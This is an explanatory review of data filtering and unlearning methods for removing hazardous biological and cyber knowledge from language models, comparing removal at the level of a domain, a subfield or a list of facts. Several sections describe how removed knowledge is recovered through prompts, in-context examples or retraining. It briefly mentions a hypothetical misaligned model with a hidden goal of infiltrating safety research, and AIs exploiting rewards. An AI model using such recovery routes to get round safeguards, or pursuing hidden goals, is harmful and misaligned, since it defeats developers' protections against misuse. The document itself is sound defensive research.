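Anthropic's descriptions are vaguer. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, and its 2026 summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 uses nearly the same words. "Classification" could mean a CBRN filter like the one Chen and colleagues built, or just a filter for low-quality web pages.

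Stella Biderman, another co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive". She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. The companies' descriptions of their filters don't include the share of documents removed, which O'Brien and colleagues published for theirs. An outsider therefore can't tell whether one of these models is missing a whole subfield or a few thousand web pages.

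### Restricting a narrow class of data

Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict hazardous data before it reaches developers. The framework that Axios covered would protect only a "narrow band" of biological data and leave most biological data open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it.

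| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | How easily viruses that infect humans spread, and how severe they are | Approved uses |
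| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than the known forms | Screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would be at BDL-0. The genomes that the Evo 2 team excluded would start at BDL-1, which has the lightest restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore let researchers use, with some oversight, the kind of data that the Evo 2 team withheld from its model. A graded scheme can do this because access to data can vary from person to person, while everyone who downloads an open model gets the same weights.

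The proposal covers newly created data, so it would do little about papers and sequences that are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak, because sharing data quickly can save lives. A hazardous subfield defined this way would change over time, but a model's training data is much harder to revise, especially after somebody has downloaded the weights.

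### What the middle position assumes

The first assumption is that experts can agree on which part of a field is hazardous. The WMDP experts agreed on a set of questions, but those questions sampled the subject and didn't define its boundary. Jaspreet Pannu, who co-wrote the BDL proposal, told Axios that there is still no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers have to make their best guess.

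Bloomfield and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They criticize existing US rules as too vague because the rules ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, yet they define their own levels by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They call these levels preliminary and want an independent board to replace them with objective definitions that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. This seems achievable for sequence databases but is much harder for ordinary text, where one review article can mix harmless background with worrying detail.

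The middle position also assumes that the hazardous subfield contains most of the danger. The best evidence for this is that Zephyr-7B's score on the 122 unpublished questions fell along with its public WMDP score. But those questions came from the same experts and the same threat models, so they can't reveal a danger that the experts overlooked. Chen and colleagues also note that general scientific ability can help with harmful tasks as well as legitimate ones. A developer who chooses to keep general biology in the model is deliberately leaving that ability in place.

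Finally, the model must not be able to rebuild the missing knowledge from the rest of the field. Roger's argument that biology is hard to rediscover without measurements supports this assumption. It may also explain why the middle position looks more promising for biology than for cybersecurity, where a capable model can work out a great deal from the code in front of it.

Evidence from biological models is less reassuring. According to Scale AI, a collaboration with Princeton University and others found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of models such as Evo 2 despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, lists among the researchers Nathaniel Li and Dan Hendrycks, who both also worked on WMDP. These models learn from biological sequences, so the finding doesn't carry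 over directly to language models. Still, the Evo 2 team had excluded a much wider class of viruses than the dangerous ones, and this apparently didn't rule out recovery.

The BDL proposal depends on a version of the same assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues expect measurements of what viruses do to matter more than genetic sequences alone, because living cells are too complex for a model to easily predict what a virus does from its sequence. They acknowledge that several models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses will fare. They write that the framework would need revision if models can generalize that well from limited kinds of data.

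### Too narrow for some, too wide for others

People who favor removing whole domains can cite the small reduction Chen and colleagues reported as a sign that removing only the hazardous subfield is too little. The model keeps the ordinary laboratory skills and background science that an attacker would also need, and a model that reasons well can do more with what remains.

One reply is that developers can adjust the boundary by lowering the score at which a classifier flags text, which catches more of the hazardous material but also discards more harmless material. Rathi and Radford found that even low-quality classifiers can be highly effective when developers do this, given enough pretraining compute. They filtered individual tokens, so a false positive didn't have to remove a whole document. However, their target was medicine, which is a whole domain. A hazardous subfield has much more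 closely related material just outside it, so a developer who keeps lowering the threshold will end up removing the domain around it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. This is a serious limit on removal, but it applies whether the model is missing a subfield or the whole domain, so it isn't much of a reason to prefer the wider target.

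People who need the hazardous subfield for their work object that removing even that much is too broad. Cybersecurity is the clearest case, because defenders study attacks to stop them. Li and colleagues concede that removing such knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. The two-model plan would help the defenders, but somebody has to maintain both models and decide who qualifies.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative to filtering, which the company calls "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. In research with Anthropic, AE Studio developed GRAM, a form of gradient routing that gives each category of dual-use knowledge its own removable group of neurons. The developer can keep or delete each group, so one training run with four categories gives 16 possible models.

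GRAM's categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, which are closer to whole domains than to hazardous subfields. This makes some sense, because a developer who can restore a subject for approved users has less need to separate its hazardous parts from the rest. But everyone else still gets a model without the subject, so GRAM helps a vetted virologist much more than a student.

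The experiments used models with up to 5 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted text, which is very different from measuring whether they can help with real tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate cleanly.

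## The case for removing specific facts

The narrowest option is to leave a hazardous field such as virology in the model and remove only a list of dangerous facts. The argument is that most knowledge in such a field is harmless or easy to find, and that the danger comes mainly from a few rare details. If so, removing those details would give most of the safety benefit, and students and doctors would barely notice the loss.

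For example, plenty of people benefit from knowing how a combination lock works, but the combination of a particular safe is useful only to someone who wants to open that safe. Nobody can work out the combination from a general understanding of locks, so a developer can remove it from a model without also removing what the model knows about locks in general.

Roger applies this reasoning to misuse. If the worry is that language models help people build bioweapons because they have memorized the necessary facts, removing those facts removes the worry. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* applies the same reasoning to misaligned AI, using the example of a model with a hidden goal of infiltrating safety research. If the model lacks information about where researchers hold the relevant discussions or what their test environments look like, it can do less damage.

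The facts removed must be both rare and necessary, because removing a fact from a model does little to hinder an attacker who can find it with a search engine or do without it.

Rare facts also seem to be easier to remove. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), researchers trained small GPT-2 models on invented biographies, repeating some more than others, and found that the more frequent ones were harder to unlearn. They saw a similar trend with real facts in OLMo-7B, an open model with a searchable training corpus.

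### What the critics concede

Some people who doubt that unlearning can remove dangerous capabilities still expect it to work for rare facts and little-known people, because these have few connections to the model's other knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning can't be a complete solution for AI safety, but they call privacy its most viable application because it involves "specific, identifiable data points". They consider the effect of particular training examples relatively straightforward to remove, general knowledge spread over many documents harder, and capabilities that combine several kinds of knowledge the hardest.

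This concession helps the case for removing specific facts only if dangerous knowledge resembles private data. Barez and colleagues mostly think it doesn't, since a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful capability. People who favor removing specific facts assume that at least some of the danger depends on details a model can't work out from its remaining knowledge.

### Separating a fact from what it shares with others

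Even if the right target is a single fact, the usual methods can't remove it without damaging other knowledge. Sondej and Yang (2025) illustrate this in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Unlearning could make "Paris" less likely at the end of this sentence by removing the model's knowledge of which city is the capital of France, but also by removing its knowledge of what "capital" means or that an answer should follow "is".

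Researchers compared the weight changes for different sentences in a small Llama model. By this measure, unlearning a sentence about Paris also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. For facts about more distant subjects, the figure was around 8%.

This happens because of how training changes the weights. For each token, the change to a layer is the product of two lists of numbers: the activations entering the layer, and the gradients coming back from the model's output, which indicate how the layer's output should change. The activations for the French and Spanish sentences are very similar because most of what they represent is general, so a change computed from them affects both facts.

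Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes the general part before computing the change:

1. Run the forget text through the model and collect the activations and gradients.
2. Find their average, and the directions in which they vary most (their *principal components*). These directions are common to many of the texts, so the method treats them as general knowledge.
3. Subtract the parts of the activations and gradients that lie along the common directions.
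4. Compute the change to the weights from what is left.

For the activations, step 3 amounts to

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{pure}} = \mathbf{a}' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{a}' \cdot \mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

where $\mathbf{a}'$ is the activation after subtracting its component along the average, and $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the $i$-th principal component. In the example, the method would subtract whatever represents capitals in general and unlearn using the part that is specific to France.

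CIR uses frequency as a stand-in for irrelevance, which makes sense for rare facts. But Sondej and Yang got their best results by finding the common directions in the forget text. If all the facts on a list depend on one hazardous parent concept, CIR will tend to treat that concept as common and leave it in place, because the method is designed to spare what the facts share, whether or not it is harmful.

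Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, provide separate evidence that shared representations cause the damage. They trained six models that separated two domains of knowledge internally to different degrees, then applied the same three unlearning methods to each. For the same amount of forgetting, damage to the most separated models was about a quarter as large under two of the methods and about three quarters as large under the third.

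### How well the selective methods work

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, using biology and cybersecurity facts from WMDP. They stopped unlearning once the model's loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%. Then they trained the model on other facts from the same category to see whether the removed facts came back.

Under the same 0.1% limit, no rival method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* allowed the rivals to do 30 times as much damage. Even so, the drop in accuracy that remained after retraining was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best rival in biology, and 30 times as large in cybersecurity. These figures come from the latest version of the paper. The conference abstract gives 30 times for biology and 6 times for cybersecurity.

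The ratios are so large partly because the best rival barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so a ratio of 80 means the rival lowered it by at most 1.25 points. The comparison still shows that CIR removed something the rivals didn't.

The choice of questions also favored CIR. Sondej and Yang started from a version of WMDP without duplicates or questions that test skills, and kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters. This left 189 biology questions and 298 cybersecurity questions, about 15% of the original number in each subject. They then dropped questions that Llama couldn't answer better than chance. These choices were reasonable for testing whether a method can remove facts, but the results provide little evidence about the other 85% of the benchmark.

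*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), a successor method by the same researchers and a colleague, also worked in a broader test. The researchers found that the common directions in the biology data corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and everyday words such as "the", while the rarer directions responded to niche content. RepSelect weakens the common directions instead of deleting them.

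They compared RepSelect with five other methods, including RMU, on three models and five datasets. Two datasets covered bad habits such as flattery, and three covered knowledge. After retraining, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the target answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best other method, with a median of 10. All the methods had the same damage limit this time, so the comparison is cleaner.

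Sondej and colleagues now recommend finding the common directions in the retain set, which should make the method less likely to protect a hazardous idea just because every fact on the list shares it.

### Removing a concept with its facts

A developer could also name a person or an event and remove the facts attached to it. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) represents knowledge as a graph, in which each concept is a node and each fact is a link between two nodes. It writes each fact as a *triplet* of subject, relation and object, such as ("Harry Potter", "study at", "Hogwarts"). A concept is an entity together with every triplet that contains it.

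Removing knowledge of Harry Potter from a model means that it should no longer answer "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort, or "Hogwarts" when asked where Harry Potter studied.

The developer doesn't have to list the facts, because the method prompts the model for triplets about the target. It then checks the triplets against the original model and trains the model not to complete them. It repeats these steps in every round to catch any remaining facts. It also trains the model against general descriptions of the target, which the original model generates at the start.

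Yamashita and colleagues removed 30 real people, one at a time, and tested the models with fill-in-the-blank questions that the original had answered correctly. Every score therefore starts at 100%. The results for Mistral-7B were:

| Training against | Target's name | Facts about the target | Other people's names | Facts about other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, by gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
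| Triplets only | 80.1% | 23.9% | 83.5% | 95.9% |
| Descriptions only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 33.1% |
| Triplets and descriptions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 84.0% |

The last two columns are more informative than the others because the researchers generally stopped training at the first check where both target scores had reached zero. The full method did much less damage than gradient ascent but was still far from precise. Llama-3.1-8B could fill in only 49.3% of other people's names after one person was removed. The questions tested only recall, not whether further training would bring the facts back.

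The method removed every tested fact about the target, even though the model had listed only 38.0% of the ones it knew (42.6% for Llama). The table suggests that this is because training against descriptions also removes unlisted facts. However, that training damages knowledge of other people. Training against triplets does little damage but leaves more facts about the target in the model.

When Yamashita and colleagues prompted the model with a ready-made set of relations, such as place of birth, it listed 88.0% of the facts, and recall of other people's names rose to 74.2%. A more complete list therefore allows more precise removal, but such a set is easier to find for facts about people than for a dangerous subject. The method also covers only facts that fit into a single triplet. Yamashita and colleagues leave knowledge of how to do things to future work, which is a large omission where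 dangerous knowledge is concerned.

### Who writes the list

Experts have to find dangerous facts before they can be removed, whereas someone who asks a company to delete their personal data can say what the data is. Sondej and Yang write that full safety in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning "orders of magnitude more facts" than they did, and that creating the data for this would take experts a lot of work. Experts can also easily miss a fact because it is rare, though its rarity makes it easy to unlearn.

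A list a hundred times as long as WMDP would cost around $20 million at the same rate, which a large AI company could afford. CIR needs less than three seconds of computation per fact on one graphics processor. But Sondej and Yang used their 0.1% damage limit on at most 165 facts at a time, and it isn't clear how many thousands could be removed under the same limit.

Asking the model to list the facts it knows would save work, but it can miss some. In the experiment with triplets only, training continued until the model could no longer produce a valid triplet about the person, yet it could still fill in 23.9% of the facts when prompted. When Yamashita and colleagues examined the 37 triplets that a model produced about Jesus, the central facts tended to come before the marginal ones, so a model is likely to list dangerous facts last if they are obscure.

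The list is also dangerous. Sondej and Yang found that short sentences containing only the essential fact caused much less damage than longer ones, and they recommend writing forget sets this way. But a collection of dangerous facts without harmless text around them is what an attacker would want. They acknowledge that publishing such a dataset would be a security risk, and want specialized bodies to coordinate its creation and use.

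Companies could keep the list secret, as they already do with information of similar value, but outside researchers then couldn't check what it covers. Proxy questions like those in WMDP are safe to publish, but they help only if the removal spreads beyond the listed facts. Methods like CIR try to prevent this, so a precise method probably needs the real list.

In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) object to including any sensitive information in the training data for unlearning. Their method instead deliberately uses model collapse, the loss of information that can occur when a model trains on its own output. They developed it for private information. It may reduce how much sensitive text a developer has to handle, but someone still has to decide what the model should forget.

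### Facts that nobody listed

The most serious weakness is that a precise method doesn't remove dangerous facts that are missing from the forget list. The tests of CIR and RepSelect can't measure this, because every WMDP fact they used was on the list. The model may also be able to infer a removed fact from others that remain.

Even a listed fact may need entries in several languages. When Sondej and Yang unlearned the sentence about Paris in English with an ordinary method, the effect was 54% as strong on the German version, 16% on the Russian and 4% on the Portuguese. They conclude that developers would have to unlearn the fact in other languages too.

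One reply is that the list doesn't have to be right the first time. Barez and colleagues compare writing it to writing a reward for an AI that learns by trial and error, where designers often have to revise the reward after the AI exploits it in an unexpected way. Developers could likewise add facts to the list as testers find more that remain in the model. But each new round of removal adds to the damage that earlier rounds did to the model.

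Revision also requires control of the model, so it comes too late for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

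## The case that no level separates safe from dangerous knowledge

Some critics argue that no level of the hierarchy usefully separates safe from dangerous knowledge. People who want to remove a domain, a subfield or a list of facts disagree about which level to use, but they all assume that one will work. In the critics' view, dangerous knowledge is mostly harmless knowledge put together in a particular way. Someone can put the parts back together if a developer leaves them in the model, but removing them also removes a lot of harmless knowledge.

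### Cats, tigers and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, explain the problem with three animals. They imagine a model whose smallest pieces of knowledge, which they call *axioms*, are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. The model builds three concepts from them:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

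Suppose the developer forbids any reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still knows what a cat is, and it still knows "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras. A user can therefore write that a "stripecat" is a big cat with stripes, and then ask about stripecats. Shumailov and colleagues call this *ununlearning*, meaning that the prompt supplies knowledge that the model lost or never had. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $x$ a question about tigers, the user is looking for a prompt such that

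$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + x) \approx M(x)$$

The developer could respond by removing some of the parts as well, but this doesn't go well:

| Removed | Can a user still rebuild "tiger"? | Harmless concept lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Yes | None |
| Tiger and cat | Yes, by describing a cat first | Cat |
| Tiger and "striped" (or "big") | No | Zebra |
| Tiger and "ear" (or "eye" or "tail") | No | Cat |

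Every part of a tiger is also part of a cat or a zebra, so the developer can't keep the model from rebuilding the tiger without also removing its knowledge of a harmless animal. Even where the entry is "No", a real model might still rebuild the tiger, because a user could describe stripes as alternating dark and light bands.

Better unlearning methods don't solve this. At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on anything about tigers, and that model could still follow the description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect this filtering to have limits too, partly because the harm in a request can depend on its context, and people can run open-weight models without the filters.

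### From the toy example to real knowledge

The tiger argument is a thought experiment, and applying it to real models requires two more claims. One is that capabilities are almost always dual-use. Comforting someone in a crisis and manipulating them both require understanding what makes people vulnerable. Even following instructions accurately is dual-use. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues give the example of high-school chemistry, which contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but they think removing all of it would go too far. They accept that some training data is dangerous enough in itself to be worth removing, but they don't think most of the risk comes from such data.

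They compare the hope for a model that can do "everything but X" to an old hope about computers, which the computer scientist Ed Felten called the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody knows how to build a PC that runs every program except the harmful ones. A machine as limited as a toaster can't design a weapon, but it also can't do most of what people use computers for.

Removing dual-use knowledge could even make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognize and avoid them.

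The other claim is that models recombine what they know. Suppose a model knows A and B, which together imply C, and the developer wants to remove only C. There are three options:

1. Remove A or B, which loses something harmless.
2. Remove the model's ability to draw inferences, which makes it nearly useless.
3. Stop the model from drawing this one inference while leaving all the others alone.

The third option requires the model to learn an odd exception to a general skill. Training tends to favor simpler patterns, so the exception would probably be shallow and easy to get around, or it would spread and damage other reasoning.

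*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) describes how the damage spreads when a developer chooses the first option. Removing concept A may require removing its building blocks B and C, and this harms another concept, D, which also depends on B. The paper also cites Barez and colleagues for the claim that models "can" reconstruct removed capabilities from harmless fragments. But Barez and colleagues wrote that models "may" do so, which is a prediction more than a finding.

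Rinberg and colleagues also illustrate how gradually a dangerous topic gives way to harmless ones. They ranked Wikipedia articles by similarity to a topic. For an influenza virus, the closest articles were about other influenza viruses, followed by common cold viruses, then herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and eventually lists of films. The ranking has no obvious place to stop removing. However, a ranking spaces its entries evenly, so it would look gradual even if there were a sharp boundary between dangerous and harmless material.

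### How far back the removal would have to go

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, has a name for everything a developer would have to remove to get rid of a result for good. The *forget-closure* of a result $T$, written $\mathcal{F}(T)$, contains:

- direct statements of $T$, including proofs and code
- paraphrases
- intermediate results that imply $T$
- longer chains of reasoning that lead to $T$
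- other formulations that give the same answer.

Taken literally, the forget-closure of a theorem would include the axioms of mathematics, since they imply it. Yang avoids this by leaving a set of permitted axioms and tools outside the closure. That is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which axioms to permit, which is the original problem of choosing a level.

Yang wants to remove knowledge from models to find out whether they can discover things or only remember them, rather than to make them safer. In his proposed test, a developer removes a result with its forget-closure, gives the model the permitted tools, and sees whether it can derive the result again. For example, the developer could remove the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to search for a word in a text, then ask the model for an efficient search method and check its program on hidden test cases.

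The same experiment would test the critics' claim about recombination. If the model rediscovers the algorithm, the removal was too narrow. Yang's paper contains no experiments. Even if a model did rediscover an algorithm, that wouldn't mean it could rediscover facts that depend on laboratory measurements.

### Which steps depend on the model

The overlap between tigers and zebras is a fact about animals, so it holds for any model. For narrow removal to fail because of this overlap, somebody also has to put the parts together. A model that couldn't combine ideas couldn't work out what a tiger is from any amount of training on stripes. How much of the combining the model has to do varies a lot.

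The easiest case is when the user pastes in the missing information. The model then only has to read and use it, which any capable language model can do, and which the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did. Describing the concept through its parts, as with the stripecat, requires a user who knows what to describe and somewhat more reasoning from the model.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested five unlearning methods on two models by putting biology questions with their answers into the prompt before asking questions from WMDP. With four of the methods, accuracy never rose above 29%, where guessing gives 25%. The exception was ELM, which trains a model to write about a topic as a novice would. After ELM, Zephyr-7B answered 26.6% of the WMDP biology questions correctly without examples, and 55.8% when the prompt included ordinary high-school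 and college biology questions with their answers.

This might look like good news for the other four methods, but the examples in the prompt also made those models worse at *harmless* biology. Zephyr-7B after RMU answered 47% of a set of safe, expert-level questions, down from 98% before unlearning. With examples in the prompt, it fell to about 25%. The model seems to break down whenever a prompt contains enough biology, so it can't make use of a description even if someone supplies one. A cleaner removal would leave the model able to read about biology, and therefore more open to ununlearning. (The examples also didn't state the missing facts, so this wasn't a full test of the tiger argument.)

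The critics' argument depends most on the model's own abilities when nobody supplies a description and the model has to rebuild the concept by itself. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found early evidence that models can do something like this. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model then identified the city as Paris, without examples in the prompt or any written reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later reported that models can also infer and describe a behavior that they are being trained to display.

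But the model in the Paris experiment presumably already knew about Paris, so it had to recognize a familiar city from clues. A model that had lost all knowledge of Paris could perhaps work out where the unnamed city was, but not what it was called or who lived there.

More recent evidence suggests that silent recombination is quite limited. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied models that could give X's birth date and name Y's closest friend, but could not give the birth date of Y's closest friend. The failure persisted even when the models answered 97% of the single-fact questions correctly. They tried nine ways of adding training text that combined facts. The added text helped the models answer new questions about people who had appeared in such text, but never about people who hadn't. *Why Knowing Both Hops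 Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research that traces part of the problem to the network's later layers, which often fail to use the friend's identity even when earlier layers retrieve it correctly.

These limits apply when a model has to answer immediately. If it can reason in writing, it can write down the friend's name and then look up the birthday, which turns one hard question into two easy ones. Today's models often work this way, so their failures when answering immediately offer only weak protection.

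A model still can't recover everything by reasoning. The tiger in the toy example is easy to rebuild because it is defined entirely by its parts. A real model told about a big striped cat could infer that it eats meat, but not how many of them live in Sumatra, because that number has to be measured. The tiger argument is therefore strongest for concepts and methods that follow from general knowledge, and weakest for arbitrary or measured facts. Roger draws roughly the same line between knowledge that a model could rediscover and knowledge that it couldn't, and even skeptics of unlearning often make an exception for rare facts for this reason.

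### Raising the cost of misuse

Shumailov and colleagues count unlearning as successful only if the model cannot do the forbidden thing at all. One reply is that removal only has to make misuse harder. Cooper and colleagues quote a US executive order, since rescinded, on the risk of AI "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who might seek weapons. Removal can help reduce that risk even if an expert can get around it. Someone who can describe a tiger well enough to rebuild the concept in a prompt already knows most of what matters about tigers, whereas a novice doesn't know what to put in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues also think that reasonable but imperfect efforts may be enough in some legal settings.

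This reply is convincing for complete novices, but less so for people who already know something. Cooper and colleagues describe a user who has found instructions elsewhere and needs help understanding them, and another who is missing only one detail, which looks innocent by itself. Both need the general knowledge that a narrow removal leaves in the model.

The reply doesn't fully apply to a misaligned AI either. Such an AI has no user to write the description, which removes the easiest route, but it might be able to use a lot of computation to rebuild what it lacks. To make that harder, Roger suggests in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that a developer could train the model on documents containing false facts about the target topic, so that it can't tell which of its beliefs are true. He considers this almost as good as the model knowing nothing. It would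 probably work best for arbitrary facts, since a model could catch some false claims by checking them against the rest of its knowledge.

The level still matters if the goal is to make removed knowledge harder to restore. In the toy example, a user needs one sentence to restore "tiger", or two if the developer also removed "cat". A wider removal forces an attacker to supply more information, though it never makes rebuilding the knowledge impossible. Some levels can therefore be much better than others, even if critics are right that no level separates safe from dangerous knowledge perfectly.

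### Removing harmful uses instead of concepts

Another response is to keep a dual-use concept and remove only its harmful applications, rather than look for the right concept to remove. Kale and Harris (2026) argue for this in *ConceptGuard*. For disinformation, a safe model should explain how to recognize a fake news story but not write one.

Their benchmark contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples, covering 68 concepts. The harmful half of each pair came from an existing collection of unsafe responses by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 wrote the benign half, a harmless question and answer about the same concept in a similar style. The harmful examples form the forget set and the benign ones form the retain set, so the two sets differ mainly in intent rather than topic.

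Kale and Harris first trained four models on both halves, and then applied four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers to harmful questions for harm and the answers to benign questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. *Contextual separation* is the difference:

$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness} - \text{harm}$$

They also trained two reference models on the smallest Qwen model and on Llama-3.1-8B. One learned only from the benign half. The other also learned to refuse the harmful requests. The results for Llama were:

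| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the pairs | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| After training on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Reference: benign half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Reference: benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

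Gradient ascent reduced harm by making the model unhelpful about almost everything. RMU did best among the unlearning methods, with half the separation between the two uses of the model that never saw the harmful examples. RMU's separation rose from 0.26 on the smallest Qwen model to 0.53 on the largest. But separation also rose with model size before any training on the pairs, from 0.22 to 0.38, so RMU doesn't account for all of the increase.

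The choice of method affected the overall score, but how well a concept separated relative to the others depended more on the concept and the model. On the smallest Qwen model, robotics and surveillance were among the three worst concepts under all four methods. Automation was among the three worst on Llama under all four methods, but among the three best on the smallest Qwen model under three of them. A developer therefore can't assume that a concept that separates well in one model will do so in another. These rankings cover only two models, and some concepts have few examples, so the details may be unreliable.

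Refusal training beat every unlearning method on both models where Kale and Harris tried it. They caution that the comparison isn't fair, because the refusal-trained models received extra training on refusals and the test questions closely resembled the training data. Still, the result makes sense, because refusal training teaches a model to tell harmful requests from benign ones. Unlearning that targets harmful uses also leaves the knowledge in the model, so it gives up the main advantage of removal over refusal. Kale and Harris didn't test whether attacks or further training would bring the harmful behavior back.

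The approach is also least suited to the most dangerous subjects. ConceptGuard covers harms such as fraud and disinformation but leaves out concepts that are inherently malicious or risky even to seek information about. For those subjects, there may be no harmless question to pair with the harmful one.

### Where the four views part

The people who favor a domain, a subfield, a list of facts or none of these disagree partly about values, such as how much a student's access to virology is worth. But much of the disagreement turns on four factual questions:

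1. **Does a wider removal slow relearning?** Advocates of removing a domain expect it to, because the model has less related knowledge to rebuild from. If a narrow removal lasts just as long, it is hard to justify the extra loss.
2. **Do narrow removals leak?** Removing a subfield or a list of facts works only if the model can't fill the gap from what remains. The critics expect that it can, and that better reasoning will make this easier.
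3. **How much does breadth cost benign neighbors?** A domain is a much more attractive target if its removal leaves nearby subjects intact. On the other hand, if removing even a few facts damages everything around them, a short list loses its main advantage.
4. **Can tests tell whether the knowledge is gone?** A model can score near chance because it lacks the knowledge, because it has learned to withhold it, or because it breaks down whenever the topic comes up. Unless tests can distinguish these, the answers to the other three questions aren't reliable either.

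## How quickly removed knowledge is relearned

Further training can help distinguish a model that has lost some knowledge from one that has only learned not to use it. A little training may bring the knowledge back if it is still in the weights. Otherwise, somebody has to find the material and train the model on it again.

### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

One test of removal is to train the model on the removed material and count how many steps, or weight updates, it needs to recover the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, pointed out that this count has no reliable baseline. If a model regains a subject after 200 steps, the knowledge may have been there all along, or the subject may just be quick to learn. A slow recovery is also hard to interpret, because some methods slow further training without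 removing any knowledge.

One way to test whether removed facts are still in a model's weights is to train the model on some of them and test it on others that can't be worked out from the first group. If a model trained on the year of one treaty can then give the year of an unrelated election, it can't have learned that year from the training, so the year must still have been in the weights.

They also defined removal formally. Take a question with an answer that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Now imagine that the true answer had been 1949 and that the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the answer, the weights afterwards should look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning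 method, this means

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model. But if further training on unrelated facts brings the answer back, the mutual information can't have been zero.

### Early evidence that unlearning mostly hides knowledge

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with several sets of facts, including the years of major 20th-century events, academic questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP that share little information with one another. They divided each set into five groups of 157 facts and removed all five groups with one of three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, or training on wrong answers. They then trained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth.

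They measured success with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The formula doesn't subtract correct guesses, so 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, but it is far above what guessing would give. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on the knowledge meant to be kept fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the model's accuracy on the years.

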